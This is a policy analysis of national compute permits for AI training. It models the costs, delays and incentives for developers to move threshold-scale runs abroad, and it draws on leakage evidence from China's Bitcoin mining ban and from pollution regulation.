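# Moving AI training abroad to avoid a national compute permit

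## What a compute permit is and why location matters

A compute permit is government approval that an AI developer must get before starting a training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and the largest ones use many thousands of specialized chips for months. Politicians, researchers and some heads of AI companies have discussed such rules since 2023, mostly in the United States. The rules are meant to stop dangerous models from being built, or at least to let the government review the plans of anyone who wants to build one.

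A long-standing worry about compute permits is that if only one country requires them, a developer may train a model elsewhere and bring it back. Training works the same way on chips abroad, and the finished model is a file that can be moved between countries. The country requiring the permit would then lose a data center without having screened anything. How likely this is depends on money, access to chips, the reach of national law and exactly what the permit covers.

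### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model. They can also copy the weights or send them abroad like any other file.

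The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure a total and not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. One Nvidia A100 chip, at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most American proposals, takes some 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips running flat out for half a year. (Real runs fall short of peak speed and newer chips are much faster, so this gives only a sense of scale.)

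A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies, and a threshold-scale run is one large enough to need a permit. Although the worry is about what a model can do, the threshold counts operations, mainly because a developer can estimate the count before there is a model to test. More training computation also tends to produce a more capable model. Computation at that scale is expensive, so universities and small firms stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify the amount without seeing the developer's secrets.

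Training computation is still a crude measure. The law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training computation every nine months. At that pace, a run just under a fixed threshold three years from now would match one sixteen times larger today. Heim and Koessler also cite gains from fine-tuning and similar methods after the main run, equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training computation. They would nonetheless count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1 percent to the total and partly because developers repeat it so often that constant re-measuring would be impractical. But a permit rule that counts only the main run gives developers a reason to stop just below the threshold and do the rest afterwards.

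Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter, and closer study of the model to determine which safety measures a developer must take. A permit can fit that advice if the threshold determines only who has to apply. But a permit burdens developers more than the notification and testing duties Heim and Koessler mainly had in mind, because applicants have to wait for approval.

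### How a permit would work

A developer declares how many FLOP a planned training run will use, on which chips, where, when and under what security. An authority reviews the declaration and then approves the run, approves it with conditions (such as a pause halfway for tests or tighter protection of the weights), or refuses it. Before the data center gives the developer access to the chips, its operator checks that a valid approval exists. During the run, the operator can compare actual use with the approved amount.

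*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed version of this, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer planning a run above some large threshold first applies for a Training Authorization, which sets out the model, a timeline and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures before granting it. During training, the regulator monitors the run and lists the requirements for legal deployment, while the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the experiments succeed, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of use.

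The scheme requires approval before training and again before release, and a compute permit in the strict sense is only the approval before training. The argument for requiring it is that a finished model can do harm before release, because thieves can steal the weights or the developer can use the model internally. But the regulator knows least before training, when it has only a plan and a forecast, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that capabilities can appear abruptly as models grow. The regulator would have to base a refusal on the developer's security, record and predictions, so the permit would assess the developer more than the model.

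The check at the data center is the least settled part. *Certified Safe* lists better tracking and detection of computing use among its urgent recommendations, which suggests the tools weren't ready in 2024. When a developer owns its data center, the same company is also both applicant and checker. And a government can require the check only from operators it has power over. The *Certified Safe* summary lists five main challenges, including firms deploying unapproved models, for instance internally, and the burden on American innovation, but it doesn't list developers moving training abroad.

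Several weaker rules are often called licensing. Under a reporting duty, a developer must inform the government but can proceed without its approval. A published safety framework is a developer's own account of how it will handle severe risks, which the law may then require it to follow. An audit has an outsider check the developer's conduct. A release rule applies when a developer offers a model to users, wherever it trained the model. It can be as strict as a permit, and can even let the government veto the release, but by then the training run is over and the weights exist. Only a compute permit makes it unlawful for a developer to start the run before the government has answered.

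### From licensing proposals to reporting

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. *Certified Safe* counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as supporters of approval regulation, based on papers they gave the Senate that year. It also lists the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published that September as supporting the approach.

The government adopted a milder rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they did not have to wait for permission. They also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order had little effect at first because no model had crossed the threshold when *Certified Safe*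 appeared in 2024, although training computation was then growing about fourfold a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill with its own compute threshold, but the governor had vetoed it.

After the order ended, a 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill reused its threshold and would require federal evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, changing that definition would require a joint resolution of Congress.

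### The law in December 2026

No American law in force requires approval before a training run. The closest thing in practice applies to releasing models. The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 and has since been reviewing advanced models under an unpublished framework. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the plan as voluntary, with doubts about whether it really was. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system. California, New York and Illinois have lighter laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

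The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. LegiScan's bill-tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the original run as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, which Heim and Koessler leave out.

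Duties would grow with the size of the company. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when it deploys one and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

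One clause requires a filing that resembles a permit, but the department does not approve or reject it. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a covered model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains nothing about the planned run. The penalty for not having a statement on file is $10,000 a day, which is a small amount for a company of that size.

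The power to stop a training run comes from the section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could also bring prison. Unlike a permit, which a developer needs before starting a run, this system would let the run go ahead until the government found a reason to halt it. In a hearing, the government would have to justify the order. IAPP's *A view from DC* had already described an earlier draft, from June, as "not one of pre-market review or licensing" because it relied on private audits after training.

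*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan now has a revised version of the bill, which Obernolte has not formally signed on to. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have barred new state duties on the same subjects. Two newer proposals go further. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much like the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let a federal center require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious candidate for such an input, so the act could lead to a cap on training runs, though not clearly to a permit for each one.

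The bill closest to a compute permit is probably Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. Accounts differ on what follows the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would require federal approval before deployment, which would regulate release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, interprets the bill as creating a permit process for development itself, with the new department free to define "advanced" and change the definition as the technology changes. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. A Democratic majority is about to take over, but Wilkins leaves open whether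 the party's moderates will support the bill.

We also know of no law in force outside the United States that requires approval before a general-purpose training run, though we may have missed one because the published debate is overwhelmingly American. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission and manage risks, but does not make them wait for approval. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training computation as one criterion for "critical AI," which would need stricter safety and security measures.

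### Four things a permit can attach to

Lawmakers who want to require a compute permit have to decide what connects a training run to their country. They can base the requirement on the location of the run, the developer, the chips, or the market where the developer sells the model. For example, an American company might plan a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and want to avoid applying for a permit.

If the permit attaches to the place, it covers every threshold-scale run in a US data center, whoever orders it. This version is the easiest to enforce because the data center and its power supply can't move. But a company can avoid it by renting chips in another country, training there and sending the weights home. Choosing where to train in order to avoid a rule is called training-location arbitrage.

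A permit requirement that applies to the developer would still apply if the company trained its models abroad. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. It imposes duties on any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a covered model, and the definition doesn't mention where the chips are located. Whether a country may regulate that far beyond its borders depends on international law as well as on how the statute is drafted. The Act does not cover foreign developers with no American business, and possibly would not cover a new foreign company that the American company's former staff set up to avoid the Act.

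A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can regulate training abroad by requiring buyers, as a condition of sale, to get approval for large training runs. The requirement doesn't cover chips from other suppliers or chips that buyers already own without such a condition.

If the permit were enforced through market access, a developer that trained a model without approval could not sell it in the United States. This would cover any company, American or foreign, that wants American customers. It would not cover a developer that uses its model only internally or sells it only in other countries, and it would do little about weights that someone has released for free online. The government would also learn about the training run, if at all, only after the model exists.

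Lawmakers would be wise to combine these hooks, but even all four together don't cover a foreign developer that trains in its own country, on chips the United States doesn't control, for customers outside the United States. Leakage is the share of restricted activity that continues in another country instead of stopping. Such a run doesn't count as leakage because it was never going to take place on American soil. A country that wants a permit in order to prevent a certain kind of model still has to worry about it.

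## What it takes to move a training run, and when it pays

A company that wants to train abroad to avoid an American permit needs a foreign data center with enough chips and power. It also has to get its training data there, run the machines remotely and bring back the weights. Data, staff and weights can cross a border within days, but a company without access to a suitable data center may wait a year or more for one.

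### How long the run takes and what it costs

Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold in most American proposals. That is large but not far-fetched. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half as much. The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

days = FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

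Suppose the developer has 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run achieves 35 percent of that peak in practice (its utilization). Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the cluster does about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It finishes the run in about 147 days, after 353 million chip-hours.

NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision for a board of eight B200s, or 4.5 × 10^15 per chip. That is twice the figure above, apparently because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the values because they are zero. Large training runs generally can't use sparsity. A developer could instead double the speed by training at 8-bit precision and finish in as little as 74 days, though lower precision can make training unstable. On the other hand, if its engineers got only 30 percent utilization from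 an unfamiliar foreign cluster, the run would take 171 days.

Some sites are already faster than this example. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Atlanta site would need a little over two months for 10^27 FLOP. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the example run to about a week. If foreign sites ever get that large, a government that wants to stop a run abroad will have very little time to discover it.

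A smaller cluster can do the same run more slowly, but a run can take too long to be worth doing. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes plans for about 36,000 B200s, which would need about 408 days. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a rival starting when that run ended could match it with about a third of the computation. Epoch AI uses this kind of algorithmic progress, along with trends in hardware and budgets, to estimate the longest run worth doing.

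At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 147-day run costs about $0.9 billion, but reported B200 rents for late 2026 are much higher. In June, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, put the rent at $5.10, up from $2.63. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report from early December, gives two index prices: $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and $8.92 from the data company Ornn. At those prices, the run would cost $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion. List prices are in the same range. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, announced an increase from $7.15 to $8.50 for October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

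Older chips don't get around this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October price for the H100, the generation before the B200, that looks close to $2.50. But an H100 does less than half as much work per hour as a B200, so the same run would still cost about $2.2 billion. Buying in bulk may not help much either. Harmon (2026) calculates from a SpaceX filing that Anthropic pays $7.78 per chip-hour for xAI's clusters in Memphis, under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month.

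The $2.50 figure is more realistic for a developer that owns its foreign site. The software firm IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that owning a rack of GB300s, a newer Nvidia model, costs $2.60 to $2.90 for each hour a chip is in use, if the rack is busy 80 to 90 percent of the time. So $0.9 billion is roughly an owner's cost, and a renter should expect to pay two or three times as much.

### Getting chips and power

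The quickest way to get a foreign cluster is to rent one that is already running. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so they need to be in one place or at a few sites with very fast links between them. A hundred thousand chips scattered across fifty providers would be of little use. The host country also needs to have a cluster that large and be able to get advanced chips under American export rules.

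The supply of clusters to rent varies greatly from year to year, and in early 2026 there was little. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers were keeping what they had even after prices rose. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. By June, according to 中财网, a buyer ordering just 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

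The market may now be loosening, but reports conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that chip rents had risen over the year even as the prices customers pay for AI plunged. Сизов quotes Ornn's head of markets on a small, one-time dip after new American limits on Chinese customers' remote access to chips. Both B200 indexes were higher in December than three months earlier. The index prices seem the better evidence, though unsold servers could take a while to affect them.

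The head of the cloud company General Compute estimated in Сизов that the same limits would return perhaps one gigawatt of computing to the market. Each B200 can draw up to 1,000 watts, so the example cluster needs 100 megawatts for its chips alone, and perhaps 150 to 200 including cooling and other equipment. A gigawatt could power five or six such clusters, if the chips were in the right places and one customer could obtain them.

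If no cluster is available, the developer has to fill an existing building with new chips or build from scratch. Filling a building takes as long as getting the chips, which by mid-2026 could be more than a year. Building from scratch also takes land, construction, cooling equipment and a power connection as large as a small city's. Power is often the slowest part because the utility may have to build lines and substations first. However, xAI says it got its first 100,000 chips in Memphis running in about four months in 2024, using an empty factory and mobile gas turbines. But it had a huge chip order ready and a cooperative local government, and a developer avoiding its own government's permit may not find both abroad.

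### Moving the data, the staff and the weights

The other steps are quick. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token (a short piece of text), so a run of 10^27 FLOP on a model with two trillion weights uses about 83 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is about 330 terabytes of text, which takes three days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Images and video would add more, but the developer can send them while it sets up the cluster or during the run.

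A developer can also carry its data on a plane. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there and planned to bring the finished model home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* assumes that each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, but 80 terabytes in total is much more plausible for ordinary drives. A 10-gigabit link would have carried that in 18 hours, so the engineers presumably didn't have one or didn't want to use it. Malaysia's government was still checking the account when Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) appeared.

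The trip took several months to prepare, according to Tom's Hardware, so even a small move like this one needs some organization. If each server held eight chips, the company had about 2,400. Even at a B200's speed, those chips would perform only about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 147 days, a quarter of the usual American threshold. The case is good evidence that companies will send data abroad to use chips there, but we can learn little from it about how easily they could find 100,000.

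Cloud customers routinely operate clusters remotely, and Anthropic already uses clusters that belong to another company. Engineers log in to start jobs, watch for errors and restart the run from a saved copy after a failure, while the data center's own technicians replace broken parts. Some engineers might need to travel for the first few weeks to get the software working on the new network. Security is harder, because the host's staff have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. A careful developer would pay for extra protection. Without it, the weights might be less secure than a permit would have required.

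Bringing the weights back is the fastest step. Two trillion weights at two bytes each make a 4-terabyte file, which takes about 53 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The files needed to resume an unfinished run are several times larger but would still take less than a day. If a government ordered a halt midway, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, a developer with chips available abroad could send those files there and continue the run. The developer may not need to bring the weights home at all, since it can run the model abroad and serve American customers over the internet.

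### When leaving pays

A developer that could train in either country can compare what each would cost. At home it pays a compliance cost K, waits d months for a decision, and runs a chance q of refusal. Abroad it pays an extra cost C, loses s months to setting up, and runs a chance x that somebody stops the run. If a month is worth v to the developer and losing the run costs L, then it does better to move when:

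K + dv + qL > C + sv + xL

The values below are illustrative. We know of no published estimates for most of them.

| | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | K = $20 million | C = $90 million |
| Delay | d = 2 months | s = 1 month |
| Chance of losing the run | q: varies by applicant | x: varies with the law |

The other two values are v = $300 million and L = $5 billion. The extra cost of $90 million is about a tenth of the run's price at $2.50 per chip-hour. The one-month set-up delay assumes that the developer already has a foreign cluster or can rent one immediately. As a rough check on v, renting the example cluster for a month would cost about $180 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and about $480 million at SemiAnalysis' December price.

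Suppose a strong applicant, with good security and a clean record, has a 2 percent chance of refusal. Staying costs it $720 million: $20 million for the application, $600 million for the delay and $100 million for the risk of refusal. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone stops a foreign run, moving costs $890 million: $90 million for the move itself, $300 million for the delay and $500 million for the risk of being stopped. The applicant stays because that is $170 million cheaper.

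If a weak applicant has a 60 percent chance of refusal and nothing else changes, staying costs $3.62 billion, $3 billion of it from the risk of refusal. Moving still costs $890 million, so the applicant leaves, and would do so even if the extra cost abroad were many times higher.

In the third case, home law changes to reach runs abroad well enough to raise x to 70 percent. Moving then costs the weak applicant $3.89 billion and staying costs it $3.62 billion, so it stays and applies for the permit.

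The strong applicant stays by a narrow margin, and would leave too if the review took two and a half weeks longer or if x fell below about 6.6 percent. With the figures in the table and x at 10 percent, any applicant with more than a 5.4 percent chance of refusal does better abroad. A government can make staying less costly by reviewing applications faster or by letting developers apply early. A developer that files two months before its chips are ready loses no time, which reduces the strong applicant's cost of staying to $120 million.

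Paying late-2026 rents doesn't change much as long as the developer can use its chips at home to serve customers or can rent them out. Its extra cost is then only the difference in cost between the two countries. If the chips would stand idle, the whole foreign rent is an extra cost. Moving would then cost the weak applicant about $3.1 billion at SemiAnalysis' price, and it would still leave, but at Ornn's price the move would cost about $3.9 billion and it would stay. The chips seem unlikely to stand idle in a year when customers have had trouble finding chips.

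### Why likely refusals leave first

Each extra percentage point of refusal risk adds $50 million to the cost of staying and nothing to the cost of moving. So if developers differ only in their chance of refusal, the ones most likely to be refused gain the most from leaving. This undermines a permit, because the government would review the plans of careful developers and miss many of the runs it would have wanted to stop.

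This pattern depends on the government refusing the right applicants. It might be more likely to refuse a safe new company with poor paperwork than a reckless one with good lawyers. The chance of being stopped abroad, x, may also vary between applicants. A foreign host that looked at the same security record might turn the weak applicant away, and a home government that could act abroad would probably go after the worst runs first. Either would weaken the pattern. But with q at 60 percent and x at 10 percent, x would have to rise more than sixfold for the weak applicant before it stayed.

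The weak applicant could also become a strong one by spending more on security and testing. How much it would spend depends on the cost of moving abroad, so a government can demand less when moving is cheaper. In the first two cases, moving costs $890 million and a strong applicant's total at home is $720 million, so improvements are worth making only if they cost less than $170 million. When x is 70 percent, the developer would spend up to about $3.2 billion on improvements rather than leave.

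There is also a problem with treating refusal as the end of the run. A developer can apply at home, wait for the answer, and move only if the answer is no. With x at 10 percent, a refusal then costs it $890 million instead of $5 billion. On these numbers, developers with less than about a 30 percent chance of refusal should apply first and keep the foreign option in reserve, while those above 30 percent should leave at once. (A refusal would alert the government to the project and probably raise x, which is another reason for a weak applicant not to ask.)

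This makes the third case less reassuring. Raising x to 70 percent persuades the weak developer to apply, but if the government refuses, the developer can still move at an expected cost of $3.89 billion, which is less than losing $5 billion. A refusal would stop the run only if x were above 92 percent or the developer lost more from a stopped foreign run than from a refusal. If fines and criminal charges added $2 billion to the loss from a stopped foreign run, moving at an x of 70 percent would have an expected cost of $5.29 billion, and the developer would do better to give up.

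### Developers with no foreign site

The estimates so far assume that moving to a foreign cluster delays the run by a month. If the developer has to build the cluster from bare ground, which would take 18 months at a fairly quick pace, the delay alone costs $5.4 billion and the whole move costs $5.99 billion. The weak applicant then stays, even with x back at 10 percent. It would stay even after a refusal, because moving now costs more than losing the run. (A delay can't really cost more than the whole run is worth, but capping it at $5 billion doesn't change the result.) Longer builds strengthen the case for staying. For a developer that has to build abroad, the permit therefore works without any foreign cooperation.

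Moving abroad stops being worthwhile at a wait shorter than 18 months. A weak applicant leaves without applying if it can have a site ready within about 10 months, and one that has already been refused leaves if it can have one within about 15. With the wait for chips at 12 to 15 months in mid-2026, a building that lacks only chips is a borderline case. A build as fast as xAI's in Memphis would make leaving easy, at a cost of about $1.8 billion. A glut of chips would also make leaving easy, so a permit could work one year and fail to keep many training runs in the country the next, without any change in the law.

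The value of a month matters as much as the length of the build. A company racing for customers loses a great deal by being 18 months late, and for the largest developers $300 million a month may be too low. But a developer that wants a certain capability for its own use, and doesn't care about being first, might put v at $30 million. Even with an 18-month build, moving would then cost it $1.13 billion, compared with $3.08 billion for staying with a 60 percent chance of refusal. With the other values unchanged, the weak applicant moves whenever a month is worth less than about $150 million.

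Waiting also makes training cheaper. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly eightfold in 18 months. A developer that waited for its site to be built could therefore train a model as good as the one it first planned and pay far less for the computation.

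Developers can also shorten the delay by starting early. The rule counts only the delay after the date when training would otherwise have begun, so a company that starts an 18-month build at least eight months before that date cuts s to ten months or less, which is short enough for a weak applicant to leave. A bill that takes a year to pass and another year to come into force gives more than enough warning. Once the first site is running, the developer can use it for the next run with hardly any delay, so a developer that kept its first run at home under the permit may move its second.

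## What happened when other activities were restricted in one country

No country has required a compute permit, so nobody has measured how much AI training would move abroad because of one. The closest evidence comes from other activities that one country restricted while its neighbors did not. Bitcoin mining, which China banned in 2021, is the most similar because it is also computation. Economists have studied leakage, the movement of restricted activity abroad, for much longer in polluting industries. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a single case, but it shows what can happen to a company that changes countries and keeps its old customers.

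### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess at the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoins. A miner's computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses it makes per second. The hashrate of the whole network is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap.

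On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Within a month, the four provinces with about 90 percent of Chinese mining had all issued strict orders against it, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). Sichuan told its electricity companies to immediately stop supplying miners.

The best record of what followed is a map from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. According to the centre's *Methodology*, the map relies on data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools report where their members' internet addresses are and together cover about a third of the network. The shares below come from Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) and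 *Geographic shift* (2021), and from the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of world hashrate | Sept. 2019 | April 2021 | Aug. 2021 | Jan. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share had been falling for at least a year and a half before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole shift. The rise in the American share between April and August 2021 also overstates American growth. If Chinese miners had shut down and nothing else had changed, the American share would still have risen from 16.8 to about 31 percent, because the total would have shrunk. The absolute figures are better evidence of growth. American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January, but it had already grown by two thirds in the first half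 of 2021.

World hashrate recovered quickly after the ban. It fell by 38 percent in June, Rauchs reported, then rose by 20 percent over July and August. It hit its low on 27 June and was almost back to its pre-ban level by 21 December. Some of the recovery came from new equipment that miners would have bought anyway. But George and colleagues found that Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30 percent relative to similar products. American imports rose 58 percent by the same kind of comparison, and the machines went mostly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

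Kazakhstan also took in many miners, until its power grid began to fail. Repeated outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work, and the government then raised their taxes. A host country can therefore become unable or unwilling to support a relocated industry within months.

### Mining that stayed in China

China's reported share of world mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thought it more likely that many miners had kept operating through the summer and routed their connections through foreign servers. The map also gave Germany and Ireland several percent of world mining, though the center knew of no meaningful mining in either country. But the network lost more than a third of its computing power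 in June, so covert mining that summer must have been well below China's earlier level.

The published Cambridge map of Bitcoin mining ends in January 2022. Later figures come mainly from Hashrate Index, a data service of the mining company Luxor, and aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) cited Hashrate Index data that put China's share of world mining at 14 percent at the end of October 2025, and another firm's estimate of 15 to 20 percent. One miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the province has a lot of electricity it can't send elsewhere. A source at an equipment maker pointed to local governments that had built too many data centers.

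The Chinese authorities are still trying to enforce the mining ban. In December 2025, shutdowns in Xinjiang took about 400,000 machines offline, and China's hashrate fell from 145 to 125 EH/s, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Eight government departments restated the ban in February 2026 and said that existing mines would be closed, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation, stablecoins and other virtual currency*. In the third-quarter edition of the Luxor figures, Philpot put China at about 115 EH/s, or 12 percent of the world total.

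That is probably more than China had before the ban. In April 2021 it had 46 percent of a network running at somewhat under 200 EH/s, or about 90 EH/s. Newer machines do far more guesses per unit of electricity, so the mines may well use less power than they did then. But a government that had banned mining to limit the computation itself would have achieved little after five years.

### How much of the mining moved

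George and colleagues come closest to a leakage rate. They compared electricity use in mining and non-mining regions of China and the United States, before and after the ban, with data up to July 2023. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in each of four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of five American mining states, so:

leakage = (5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) = 31 percent

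For electricity from fossil fuels the figure was 37 percent. These numbers are less firm than they look. When the same economists analyzed each country separately, they got a smaller Chinese cut of 1,170 GWh per province and nearly the same American increase, which would make leakage 44 percent. Their comparison of whole countries put the American increase at 8,034 GWh a month, more than the entire Chinese cut, though they considered that estimate quite large and it doesn't account for weather. The 31 percent also leaves out every destination except the United States. (The country comparison found no significant change in electricity use in the other mining countries.)

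The unit of measurement matters more than any of these points. Electricity is the right measure for a study of carbon emissions, but a compute permit restricts computation. Miners in the rest of the world and covert miners in China had replaced nearly all of the lost hashrate within six months. World hashrate would presumably have grown even more without the ban, so this doesn't prove that leakage was 100 percent, but it suggests that the leakage rate for computation was well above a third.

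The way Bitcoin pays miners is one reason to expect that restricting AI training would push less activity abroad than restricting mining in China did. The Bitcoin network issues new bitcoins at a nearly constant rate, however many machines take part. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more per machine, which immediately rewarded expansion in places like Texas or Kazakhstan. If a government refuses one company's training run, the company's competitors may gain some customers, but nobody abroad automatically receives its income.

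China also banned mining outright, which is equivalent to a 100 percent chance of refusal in the decision rule above. The Bitcoin figures are therefore a better guide to what refused applicants would do than to what developers as a whole would do.

### Factories under pollution rules

Companies facing pollution rules could usually pay to comply. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, measured how American multinationals responded to the Clean Air Act Amendments, which Congress first passed in 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency set limits for several air pollutants and checked each year which counties exceeded them. Factories that emitted a pollutant had to meet much stricter requirements in counties over the limit for that pollutant than in counties under it.

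This let Hanna compare companies within the same industry. Two chemical companies faced the same oil prices and recessions, but one might have most of its plants in counties over the limit and the other very few. Using confidential Commerce Department data on individual firms from 1966 to 1999, Hanna found that companies expanded more abroad when more of their American plants came under the strict rules. Regulation raised their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The heavily regulated firms did not favor developing countries, where environmental law tends to be weaker.

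Both percentages measure growth in the companies' foreign business, not the share of American production that left, so neither is a leakage rate. In the 2006 working paper, Hanna put the increase at only about 0.6 percent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. But a company could also escape the rules by moving to a cleaner American county, and some presumably did. Hanna therefore treats the result as a lower bound for the effect of a uniform national rule, which is what a compute permit would be.

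These factories also had little reason to fear refusal. Regulators required better equipment but seldom told a company that it couldn't make its product. The factories therefore resemble the strong applicant in the previous section, for whom staying was slightly cheaper. Hanna's results may be a fair guide to what such developers would do, but they provide almost no evidence about a developer that expects a refusal.

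Research on carbon emissions reports leakage directly. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) defines it as the change in emissions in the rest of the world as a share of the reduction in the countries that adopt a climate policy. Across 310 estimates from 25 studies, the paper found average leakage of 14 percent, with a typical range of 5 to 25 percent. At the average rate, if those countries cut 100 tons, emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tons.

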